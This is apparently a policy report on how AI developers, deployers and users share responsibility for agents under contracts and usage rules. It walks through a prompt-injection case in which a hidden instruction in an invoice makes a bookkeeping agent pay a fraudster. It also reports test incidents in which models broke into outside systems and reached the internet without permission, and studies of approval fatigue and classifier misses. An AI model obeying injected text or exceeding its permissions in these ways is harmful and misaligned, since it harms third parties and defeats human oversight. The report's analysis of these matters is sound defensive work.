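If one of these agents bought the plane ticket in OpenAI's cheesecake story today, this clause would make the user responsible for it, at least between OpenAI and the user, and the user would have to take the matter up with the card company. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the product in this case, so it could have prevented the mistake in either role.

The terms are similar for outside services that an agent uses. ChatGPT users are "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps, such as a restaurant's booking system. OpenAI may review these apps but has no obligation to. It warns users in capital letters not to enable an app unless they know and trust the underlying application and have read its terms and privacy policy. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for third-party features that business customers choose to use.

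Deployers answer for more people than users do. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer is responsible for all activity under its account. For the small firm, that includes whatever its own customers do with the assistant. OpenAI makes anyone who builds a "GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT, solely responsible for its configuration and for any output based on that configuration. This applies only between the builder and OpenAI, so it doesn't settle what the builder owes to the people who use the GPT.

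### Who pays for a loss

The table compares the terms of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's cap for businesses comes from ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. This is an automated summary that no person had reviewed, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The entry on claims against OpenAI also comes from ConductAtlas.

| Question | Anthropic, businesses | Anthropic, individuals | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
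| Who answers for an agent's actions? | The customer, for all activity under its account | The user, for all actions | The user or business customer |
| Who checks its work? | The customer, who decides where human review is appropriate | The user, before relying on it | The user or business customer, as the stakes require |
| What does the company disclaim? | Accuracy, freedom from error, third-party features | Accuracy, reliability, security, third-party services | Warranties for beta services; data passed to outside apps |
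| How far is its liability capped? | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous six months or $100, whichever is more | For businesses, payments in the previous 12 months |
| Which claims against the customer does it cover? | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property, for API and enterprise customers |
| Which claims against the company must the customer cover? | Those over the customer's data or over use that breaks Anthropic's rules | Any that arise from use of the service, including an agent's actions | For business users, third-party claims, as far as the law permits |

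Suppose the small firm pays Anthropic $500 a month, and its assistant cancels a customer's meeting, so the customer loses an important client. The customer would claim against the firm under the firm's own terms, and the firm might then try to recover the money from Anthropic. It could recover $6,000 at most, and probably nothing for the lost client, because Anthropic excludes liability for lost business, contracts and goodwill. The firm would bear the difference unless it had capped its own liability to the customer.

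Liability limits are tighter for products still in testing. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and remove any duty to cover claims against the customer. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Customers who try a new kind of agent early therefore have the least protection, while the company is still learning how the agent fails.

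Anthropic's liability cap for businesses applies to both sides, so Anthropic cannot normally recover more than a year's fees from a customer either. But the cap does not apply to indemnities, in which each side promises to defend the other against certain claims by outsiders and pay what a court awards. The two sides cover different claims.

Anthropic covers claims that a customer's authorised use of Claude, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property. The customer covers claims over its own data and any use that violates the usage policy. That policy makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its agents' actions comply. If a customer's agent broke into another company's computers during a task and that company sued Anthropic, Anthropic could therefore argue that the customer had to cover the whole claim, without a cap. The customer would not have to pay to the extent that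 the claim arose from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but these exceptions do not expressly include negligence in training the model.

Individual users promise to cover more than businesses do. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, they agree to cover claims and losses that arise from their use of the service or from its actions, even if they broke no rules. A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic, but the terms don't limit how much that user might owe.

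Even the promise to cover intellectual property claims may protect a firm less if it builds agents. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its services with technology it did not supply, and an agent usually combines a model with tools from several companies. OpenAI has a similar exclusion. It also does not cover claims if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant safety features.

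In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial Copilot customers against copyright claims over the output, provided that they used the product's built-in filters. Google announced similar cover for several of its cloud AI products a month later. Neither promise concerned mistaken actions by an agent, such as cancelling the wrong meeting. ConductAtlas quotes a clause under which business users must defend Google against certain claims about their content or their use of its services.

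### Anthropic's 2026 rules for agents

Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its usage policy partly to give clearer examples of how the rules apply to tasks that Claude performs autonomously. When Anthropic announced the revision on 8 October 2026, most headlines were about a new ban on sustained cruelty towards Anthropic's models.

The previous version had only a short clause on agents, which ConductAtlas quotes as requiring agentic uses to comply with the policy and pointing to examples on a help page. The new clause makes "users" responsible for ensuring that agents they "build or deploy" comply, including when the agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems.

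Anthropic uses "users" here to mean anyone who submits inputs to its products, including companies that build on the API and those companies' end users. The small firm and the office manager are therefore both users. If the assistant starts sending spam, each may have broken the same rule, and Anthropic doesn't specify how they should divide the work of preventing it.

Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) lists prohibited uses such as tracking people without their consent, overwhelming servers, faking engagement on social media and making unauthorised financial transactions. Most of these require a person with bad intentions, but one, using someone's stored credentials to access their account without authorisation, could happen by accident. An agent with access to a shared office computer could do this by using a colleague's saved login to finish a task.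 The examples cover what an agent must not do, but not the limits or approval steps that would stop it.

The law firm Marks & Clerk points out in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) that a company with a public chatbot built on Claude may also be exposed to what the chatbot's users do. It advises such companies to check whether their terms of use deal with conduct that would breach Anthropic's policy. Terms that do so would pass Anthropic's rules on to users by contract.

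The policy's strictest requirements apply to what Anthropic calls high-risk recommendations, which cover 11 areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. That person remains responsible for its accuracy. The people affected must also be told that AI was involved.

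Setting or changing workers' shifts is on the list, but arranging a meeting with a client is not. If the small firm's customers start using the same assistant to draw up staff rotas, they need a qualified person to review its proposals. They would not need a reviewer if a manager had already decided the shifts and the assistant only entered them in the calendar. Some decisions entirely in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, are also exempt from review where the law allows.

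The high-risk requirements now cover more of companies' internal work. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* introduced a version of the policy that took effect in September 2025 and applied these requirements only when the output went to consumers. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation of this kind, including an employer that screens job applicants.

Anthropic also added controls for agents that operate machines. They cover hardware that could injure someone and that acts on the model's output without human approval. Household devices are exempt if they can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience within the manufacturer's limits. Under the usage policy, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force or dose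 must work independently of the model.

### The rules written for the models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should treat the different parties, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. Both documents describe what the companies try to train their models to do, and both give deployers more control over the model than users have.

The Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from the "developer" (its term for the deployer, who builds a product on the model) and then instructions from the user. Other parts of the document are defaults that a developer or user can change. If the small firm tells the model never to cancel a meeting without asking, a user's request to stop asking should not override that. Text from web pages, files and tools has no authority by default, so the model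 should not obey an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation.

Anthropic ranks itself, operators and users in a similar order, but the order is not strict. Claude should treat an operator's instructions like those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unusual one if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Operators can restrict what users may change or give users more freedom, up to the operator's own level of trust.

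Operators cannot override some protections for users. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. The scheduling firm can therefore limit its assistant to calendars but should not be able to turn it against the office manager.

According to Anthropic's constitution, this order of trust reflects each party's role and its level of responsibility and accountability, and operators accept their share of responsibility when they agree to the usage policies. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic lets customers power their own products with Claude and in return makes them responsible for their accounts and for certain claims. OpenAI similarly gives business customers the right to build its API into applications for their own end users.

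The exchange is uneven, however, because the operator is responsible under the contract, while Anthropic only aims to train the model to obey. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not warrant that they will be free of errors. If the small firm clearly instructs Claude to ask before cancelling and Claude ignores the instruction, the firm is still responsible for the account, even though it used its authority correctly.

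### Approval and monitoring in the white paper and the contracts

OpenAI's white paper limited the user's part in human approval to important decisions. OpenAI's current terms go further and require users to review the agent's "actions and communications" and decide how much oversight the task needs, although the words "appropriate to the task" let them pay less attention to trivial actions. The section on agents does not commit OpenAI to provide the context it expected from deployers in its white paper. A user who approves a misleading request is still responsible for what follows.

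For ordinary tasks, Anthropic lets business customers decide where human review is appropriate. Its rules for high-risk uses are stricter than the recommendations in the white paper by Shavit and colleagues. They worried that reviewers would approve decisions without properly checking them, and Anthropic addresses that risk by requiring a "meaningful" review by someone with relevant training or experience. This should improve the review, but it also makes the reviewer answer for errors that began in the model.

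On several plans, Claude Code's classifier now reviews the agent's actions by default, but Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms still make clear that it expects individuals to check every action themselves. The classifier may well catch mistakes that a tired user would miss. But if it lets a harmful command through, the user remains responsible for an action that, under the default setting, they were not prompted to approve.

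The white paper only suggested monitoring, but OpenAI's terms make it partly the user's duty. Users have to review what the agent does and monitor any accounts it spends from. OpenAI runs monitors in its own products, but in the section on agents it doesn't promise to run them or to give users a log.

Anthropic monitors customers mainly to enforce its usage policy. Its staff look for violations and can warn customers or cut off their access. For models it designates, Anthropic may also keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it had agreed not to retain that data. This monitoring could reveal a customer who uses an agent for fraud, but it is not designed to detect that the scheduling assistant has cancelled the wrong meeting, so the customer still has to watch for that.

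The white paper also suggests an off switch, but this has become a requirement only for machines. Anthropic now requires whoever connects Claude to hazardous equipment to provide a way to stop it. The usage policy has no matching requirement for an agent that only sends emails or moves files.

### When the terms do not apply as written

These clauses bind only the parties that accepted them. The guests who receive the assistant's invitations have not, so the liability cap in Anthropic's contract does not limit what a guest could claim if the assistant leaked private information. If a guest won a claim against Anthropic, Anthropic could try to recover the money from its customer under the indemnities.

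Courts may also hold a company responsible for its software, as happened to Air Canada when it blamed its chatbot. Consumer law can override parts of a contract. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow certain disclaimers and limits, so some of its own may not apply. ConductAtlas notes that broad indemnities from consumers may be hard to enforce in the European Union, the United Kingdom and some US states. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

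Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. Anthropic's commercial terms can be changed if both sides sign, so a bank could ask for a higher liability cap or for cover against harm done by an agent. A small firm could ask too, but it has less bargaining power. Anthropic also says it may adjust its use restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm.

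## Which duties fall to several parties at once, and which to none?

The table below compares the duties that the four companies' guidance and contracts assign to each party. "None" means that a company's main documents on agents assign the duty to no specific party. Microsoft refers its customers to a separate responsibility model for autonomous agents, which may fill some of the gaps in its column.

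| Duty | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suitability testing** | Deployer or user in 2023; deployer in later guides | Developer and deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| **Limits on actions** | Deployer; developer or user may add more | Deployer | Deployer; Microsoft and the customer for Copilot | Deployer, or the user on their own computer |
| **Approval steps** | Deployer builds, user approves | Deployer builds, user approves | Deployer | Developer trains the model to pause; deployer or user sets the rules |
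| **Action logs** | Deployer keeps, user reads | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| **Monitoring** | Deployer or user | Deployer | Customer, and Microsoft on its platform | Deployer, and Anthropic in its own products |
| **Resistance to prompt injection** | None in 2023; now developer, deployer and user | Developer and deployer | Microsoft and the customer | Every party |
| **Agent identity, for outsiders** | None | None | Deployer, mainly for use inside the organisation | Developer, on conditions |
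| **Shutdown** | Deployer provides, user stops; compute provider as back-up | None, though users can withdraw an agent's authority | None | User, with Anthropic's controls; customer for dangerous machines |
| **Incident reporting** | User tells the bank about a mistaken purchase; otherwise none | None | None outside the customer's organisation | None |
| **Compensation** | Customer or user, under the contracts | None for an agent's mistakes | None for an agent's mistakes | Customer or user, under the contracts |

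The documents assign most precautions against accidents to at least one party. The tasks they leave unassigned are mainly those that matter to outsiders or that matter after something has gone wrong.

When a cell names two parties, sometimes both must act, as with approval steps, and sometimes it is enough for either one to act, as with monitoring in OpenAI's white paper. Each party has its own defences to put in place against prompt injection, but an attack may succeed even when every party has done this.

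### A false invoice

Suppose a software company (the deployer) builds a bookkeeping agent on another company's model and sells it to a small building firm (the user). The firm's bookkeeper tells the agent to deal with the week's invoices. Someone has added hidden instructions to the timber supplier's invoice, directing the agent to send $4,000 to a new bank account. The agent follows them and pays a fraudster, leaving the supplier, a third party, unpaid.

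If the model came from OpenAI, all three main parties had work to do beforehand. OpenAI trains its models to resist such attacks. In its guides, it told the software company to let users confirm what the agent does with its tools and to limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by capping payments. It also told users to check each confirmation carefully and avoid broad instructions, and "deal with the week's invoices" is a broad instruction.

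OpenAI can therefore blame the software company, which set no cap. The software company can blame the bookkeeper, who clicked "confirm", or OpenAI, whose model followed a stranger's orders. The bookkeeper can reply that the confirmation showed the supplier's name but not the new account number. Shavit and colleagues would support her, since they expect the deployer to give users enough context to understand what they are approving.

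Google's risk map makes both the developer and the deployer responsible for prompt injection, but only the deployer responsible for permissions and user approval. The software company could argue that the model needed better training against attacks, and Google could answer that no agent should pay a new account without asking the user. The example spending policy in Google's 2025 paper would have blocked the $4,000 payment but allowed a $90 one without the user's approval. The bookkeeper might then be the only person able to notice the smaller payment, but Google's scheme assigns duties only to developers and deployers, so it gives her no role.

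Under Microsoft's documents, responsibility depends on the product. If the software company built the agent on Azure, it had to check the agent's inputs, restrict its access and require human approval for high-risk operations, while Microsoft filtered what reached the model. If the building firm instead used a finished Copilot product, Microsoft wrote the software that passed the invoice to the model, yet its cloud page still makes customers accountable for mitigating prompt injection. Microsoft could in turn hold the company that trained the model responsible, but its table of duties doesn't include that company.

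Anthropic comes closest to addressing this case in its NIST filing, where it points out that a payment agent doesn't necessarily need the ability to pay arbitrary recipients. If the payment tool had accepted only account numbers the building firm had already approved, the fraud would have failed even though the model was deceived.

But this precaution requires action from three parties. The tool's maker has to offer the restriction, the software company has to turn it on, and the bookkeeper has to keep the list of accounts current. Anthropic concedes that support for such fine-grained limits is uneven, so the software company may have had no restriction to turn on. If the payment tool came from Anthropic's directory and didn't ask for confirmation, its maker also broke the directory's rules. Anthropic expects developers to train models to flag actions that are hard to undo, but its own model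 did not flag this one.

Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms, the software company is responsible for the agent's activity and can recover little from the developer. Those terms don't determine what the software company owes the building firm, or which of the missing precautions mattered most.

### Redundancy and reliance

Having several parties guard against the same attack is useful because any one of them may fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model obeys the hidden text in 10 of every 100 tampered invoices, and that a careful bookkeeper catches eight of those 10, so two fraudulent payments go through. If she assumes the model will catch the tampering and stops comparing account numbers, she may catch only three, and seven payments go through even though the building firm nominally still has two safeguards.

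The benefit also depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Anthropic makes this point about the four layers of an agent. Training catches some failures, a filter tuned to one kind of attack misses others, and firm limits on the agent's environment catch some of what remains. Anthropic concludes that a system needs different kinds of control more than extra controls of one kind. A list of approved accounts adds a lot to a well-trained model because the list works the same however persuasive the hidden text is.

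Each party also has a reason to do less when others share the duty. An approval step takes development time and annoys the software company's customers, while much of the benefit goes to the building firm. The company has less reason to add the step if it believes the model already resists most attacks. The developer can likewise justify doing less because deployers are supposed to limit the damage.

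It is often sensible for one party to rely on another. A building firm with one bookkeeper should not be running simulated attacks on a language model, and having every deployer repeat all of the developer's tests would be wasteful. But relying on another party is safe only if there is a way to find out whether it has done its part. A duty given to "developer and deployer" works better when divided into separate tasks, as the Coalition for Secure AI does for prompt injection, because each party can then ask the other about a specific task.

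### Why the parties cannot see each other's work

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) explain why it is so hard to find out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They start from the "many hands" problem, in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it. Earlier work on AI had mostly applied this to teams inside one organisation. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI products increasingly come from several organisations that pass data to one another, each keeping control of its own component. They call this an algorithmic supply chain. Shavit and colleagues cite their work in the cheesecake example.

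Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but often nothing further. In the invoice case, the developer may not know that anyone uses its model to pay bills. The software company knows this, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model or how often hidden text misleads it. The bookkeeper may not know which model the agent uses.

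This is a serious problem for risk assessment. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a proper assessment requires knowing both how a system was made and how people use it, and that in many cases no party knows enough about both. If the developer and the software company each assess their own part, both may do it soundly and still miss the fraud, because the danger comes from combining hidden text with a payment tool. Hidden text is fairly harmless to an agent that cannot spend money, and a payment tool is fairly safe if only the bookkeeper can give it instructions.

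A large AI provider also depends little on any one customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for the main function of its product. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this imbalance lets providers impose standard contracts, disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and keep the right to change or withdraw them. A small software company can ask how the developer tested its model, but it cannot insist on an answer. Providers have some reason to be helpful because the company could switch to a competitor, but technical barriers and bundled services may make switching difficult.

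Cobbe and colleagues wrote before the current generation of agents, mainly about AI services that firms connect to their own applications. Their argument probably applies more strongly to agents. They observe that a supply chain can differ each time it runs, depending on the data. An agent that chooses its own tools adds to this variation, so the deployer may learn only from the log which companies took part.

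They suggest tracing how data moves between companies, or having providers check who their customers are and what they intend to do, but they offer no concrete scheme for dividing accountability. They also concede that customer checks reveal only a step or two of the chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on how the organisations in AI supply chains are connected as relatively underdeveloped.

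*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends allocating responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. In the invoice case, the developer contributed a model that obeyed hidden text, the software company controlled the payment tool, and the bookkeeper was best placed to know the supplier's usual account. Applying these criteria gives each party a different part of the blame, which is fairer than choosing one culprit, but it doesn't settle how large each part should be.

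### Identity and third parties

OpenAI's white paper leaves it to society to make agents identifiable. Shavit and colleagues ask how "society" can practically enable identity checks for agents, and whether existing systems could help, such as the one for certifying websites. They suggest that an agent's identifier might also name the model behind it and any certificates it has earned. The authorities might also trace an agent's user through the bank account the agent uses. Shavit and colleagues want identification to remain optional in many circumstances to limit surveillance. They also expect criminals to try to fake it.

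Somebody would have to issue the identifiers, check them and deal with fakes. Developers and deployers can attach an identifier to an agent, but a bank or an airline needs a reason to trust it. Anthropic thinks developers should identify their agents to websites, but a deployer might attach its own identifier. Unless developers and deployers agree on a common system, a website might receive both identifiers or neither.

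An identifier would not have prevented the false payment, because the agent really was acting for the building firm. It would help more if the agent had harmed an outsider. If the agent had flooded the supplier's website with requests, for example, the supplier could use the identifier to find out whose agent it was. Shavit and colleagues also ask how an outsider should tell a user that their agent is causing harm, and when an outsider has the right or obligation to stop it. They leave both questions open, and the other companies' guidance adds little.

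Third parties are in a weak position partly because they had no say in the arrangement. The supplier didn't choose the agent, may not know that the building firm uses one, and cannot check its settings. It can still demand payment from the building firm, so it may suffer only a delay. A person whose private data the agent leaked would have no unpaid bill to collect, and would first have to work out which company to approach.

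### Sub-agents, outside tools and shared roles

The bookkeeping agent might give the invoice to a second agent to read and report the amount and account number. Anthropic warns in its filing that the first agent is likely to trust this report more than the invoice itself, so the fraudster's instruction gains authority as it passes between agents. But a second agent can also improve security if the deployer uses it to keep untrusted text away from the agent that makes payments.

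Anthropic raises but does not answer several questions about agents that delegate tasks to other agents, including which permissions the second agent inherits and whether it passes on the first agent's credentials if it calls a third. Anthropic says there is no established way to verify what passes between agents, and it opposes prescribing particular designs while companies are still experimenting. That is a reasonable view of the technology, but for now deployers have to decide these matters without guidance.

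In its April post, Anthropic writes that sub-agents raise new questions about how users can understand and steer work that no longer appears as a single sequence of actions. Shavit and colleagues ask how deployers can make sure agents start only sub-agents that somebody can turn off.

Most of the companies' schemes understate the influence of those who make outside tools. Anthropic explains that a compromised tool can run harmful code and insert text directly into the material the model reasons from. Anthropic's directory and CoSAI's framework give some tasks to outside suppliers, while other documents tell the deployer or user to choose tools carefully. The companies' contracts also disclaim responsibility for third-party services, so if the payment tool sent the money to the wrong account, the building firm might have to pursue the tool's maker, a company it had not known was involved.

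Two companies may also share one role. If OpenAI runs some of the bookkeeping agent's tools and the software company writes the agent's instructions, both are deployers, so a deployer's duty to keep a log falls on both. OpenAI might record which tools ran while the software company records what the bookkeeper approved, without either keeping a record that connects the two. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each activity would help only if the two companies adopt it in their contract.

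### Harm when nothing has malfunctioned

Anthropic's filing gives three examples of an agent that causes harm without any attack, software fault or misuse:

- A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
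- An agent that may not open the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and job offers in shared storage.

In each example, the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the user's stated goal. Anthropic points out that the ability to find an approach the user didn't describe is also what makes agents useful.

Every party can easily disown such failures. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay all overdue bills, and it pays one that the building firm had left unpaid because of a dispute. The developer can say that the model followed a clear instruction. The software company can say that the customer had authorised the agent to pay bills. The bookkeeper can say that nobody would have wanted that bill paid.

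According to Anthropic, NIST's existing frameworks assume that either an outsider attacks the system or a person deliberately misuses it, so they have no category for an agent that causes harm without either. The standard definition of a cybersecurity incident refers to events "without lawful authority", but the agent that paid the disputed bill had authority. An early draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI included badly specified goals among the risks, but the final version dropped them.

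The companies' documents cover part of the problem. Google's "rogue actions" include accidental ones, and Google assigns them to the deployer. In its white paper, OpenAI asks developers to give agents cautious defaults, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest, but cautions that this does not show that Claude asks at the right moments. An agent will not ask about the disputed bill if it does not notice that "overdue" is ambiguous.

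The shared terms Anthropic wants from NIST would help developers and deployers compare such cases. But the bookkeeper would still need to know whether the software company should have provided a way to mark bills as disputed, or whether she should have mentioned the dispute.

### The companies' own tests in 2026

These gaps may also arise when one company holds every role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the tasks, so it was developer, deployer and user, while Hugging Face was a third party.

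Responsibility still got lost between teams at OpenAI. One team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the agents' activity was. OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later measured the same kind of behaviour with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own figure for one set of tests, but it suggests that a deployer's instructions and harness can make a large difference even when the model stays the same.

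Outside evaluators became involved only after the event. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced a review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check OpenAI's account of what the models had done. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the models' behaviour. BeSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of METR's summary, reports that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their judgements were independent, but they relied on access that OpenAI granted.

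OpenAI then accepted several duties that the white paper had mostly described as possibilities:

- It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools.
- It is setting clearer rules for when staff must report a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart.
- After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
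- It is training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

Shavit and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty in 2023. They wrote that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents, and asked how developers or deployers could test such an agent without risking its escape.

Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic trained the models and wrote the prompt, which told them they had no internet access. Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, provided the test environment, which did have internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports.

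Irregular was therefore an evaluator that also did part of a deployer's job. Anthropic says measures on either side could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Both companies could have noticed the incidents, but neither did. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either.

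Anthropic found the three incidents after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to the company that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Acting on that basis is a good way to stop two parties from waiting for each other, but it doesn't settle how they should have divided the checks.

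The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a larger role in a separate case. Anthropic explains that the institute was running its own test of Claude Mythos 5 and had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute was both deployer and user, and Anthropic was the developer. The institute reported the model's unauthorised actions on 4 August. An evaluator that controls the test can report a failure without waiting for the developer to discover it.

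Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that both developers paused some of their training after these events. In addition to its new rules for outside testers, Anthropic promised to monitor its test records more widely and check suppliers more closely. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviours involved.

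Most of these new duties concern prevention and detection. OpenAI and Anthropic both notified organisations affected by their models, and Anthropic said it was helping those it had reached repair the damage. Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's July post mentions compensation.

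## Can deployers and users do what they are asked to do?

An approval step protects the office manager only if she understands the request, has time to read it and can refuse it. The small firm that sold her the scheduling assistant must be able to find out how the model behaves before it can judge whether the assistant suits her office. In their guidance and contracts, AI companies mostly assume that users and deployers can do these things. Researchers and the companies have begun to measure whether they can, so far mainly among people who use coding agents.

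### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers built on its API. Claude classified much of the data because privacy constraints kept staff from reading it.

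At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

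In its NIST filing, Anthropic concludes that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved", meaning that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. Users made 17% of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

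*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, ends with hypotheses for others to test. One is that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed look less closely at its approval requests. Another is that they look less closely as the requests in a session add up.

Interrupting an agent also works better for some tasks than for others. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and undo the change, but the office manager cannot take back an email to a client. Anthropic expects the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower, or to take another form, where checking an agent's work requires the same expertise as doing it.

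Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. As tasks get harder, these pauses increase faster than users' interruptions do, and Anthropic reported to NIST that they reach 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks. The pauses help because the user doesn't have to guess when to check on Claude. However, Anthropic found that Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

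### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, so they seem more willing to reject a plan than a single command.

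An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

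Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But that does not easily explain why the catch rate fell so much in longer sessions, since the testers had just as little at risk at the start.

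Reusable permission rules can reduce the number of requests users receive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that fatigue may make additional requests less effective, but it also cites a test with simulated users which showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

Even an attentive person can misjudge an agent's action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Sharing a calendar with a supplier looks harmless unless the office manager remembers that the assistant copied confidential client names into it an hour earlier. The paper also cites research by Li and colleagues in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

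Watching an agent can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors and could approve or veto its actions. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, this oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort.

Reports from outside the laboratory show both weaknesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the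 file to run.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Anthropic's classifier isn't subject to this fatigue, but it does make mistakes. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it, but it still missed 7% of the attacks in Apollo's tests. Those attacks were deliberately hard, so the figure doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

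### What OpenAI asked of ChatGPT agent's users

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, shows how a company divides the work when it both trains the model and runs the product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the product's safeguards and tests.

The user has to answer the agent's requests for confirmation, for example before it buys something or sends an email. The user also has to supervise the agent in "Watch Mode", which applies when the agent uses its visual browser while logged in to an email or bank account. In this mode, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

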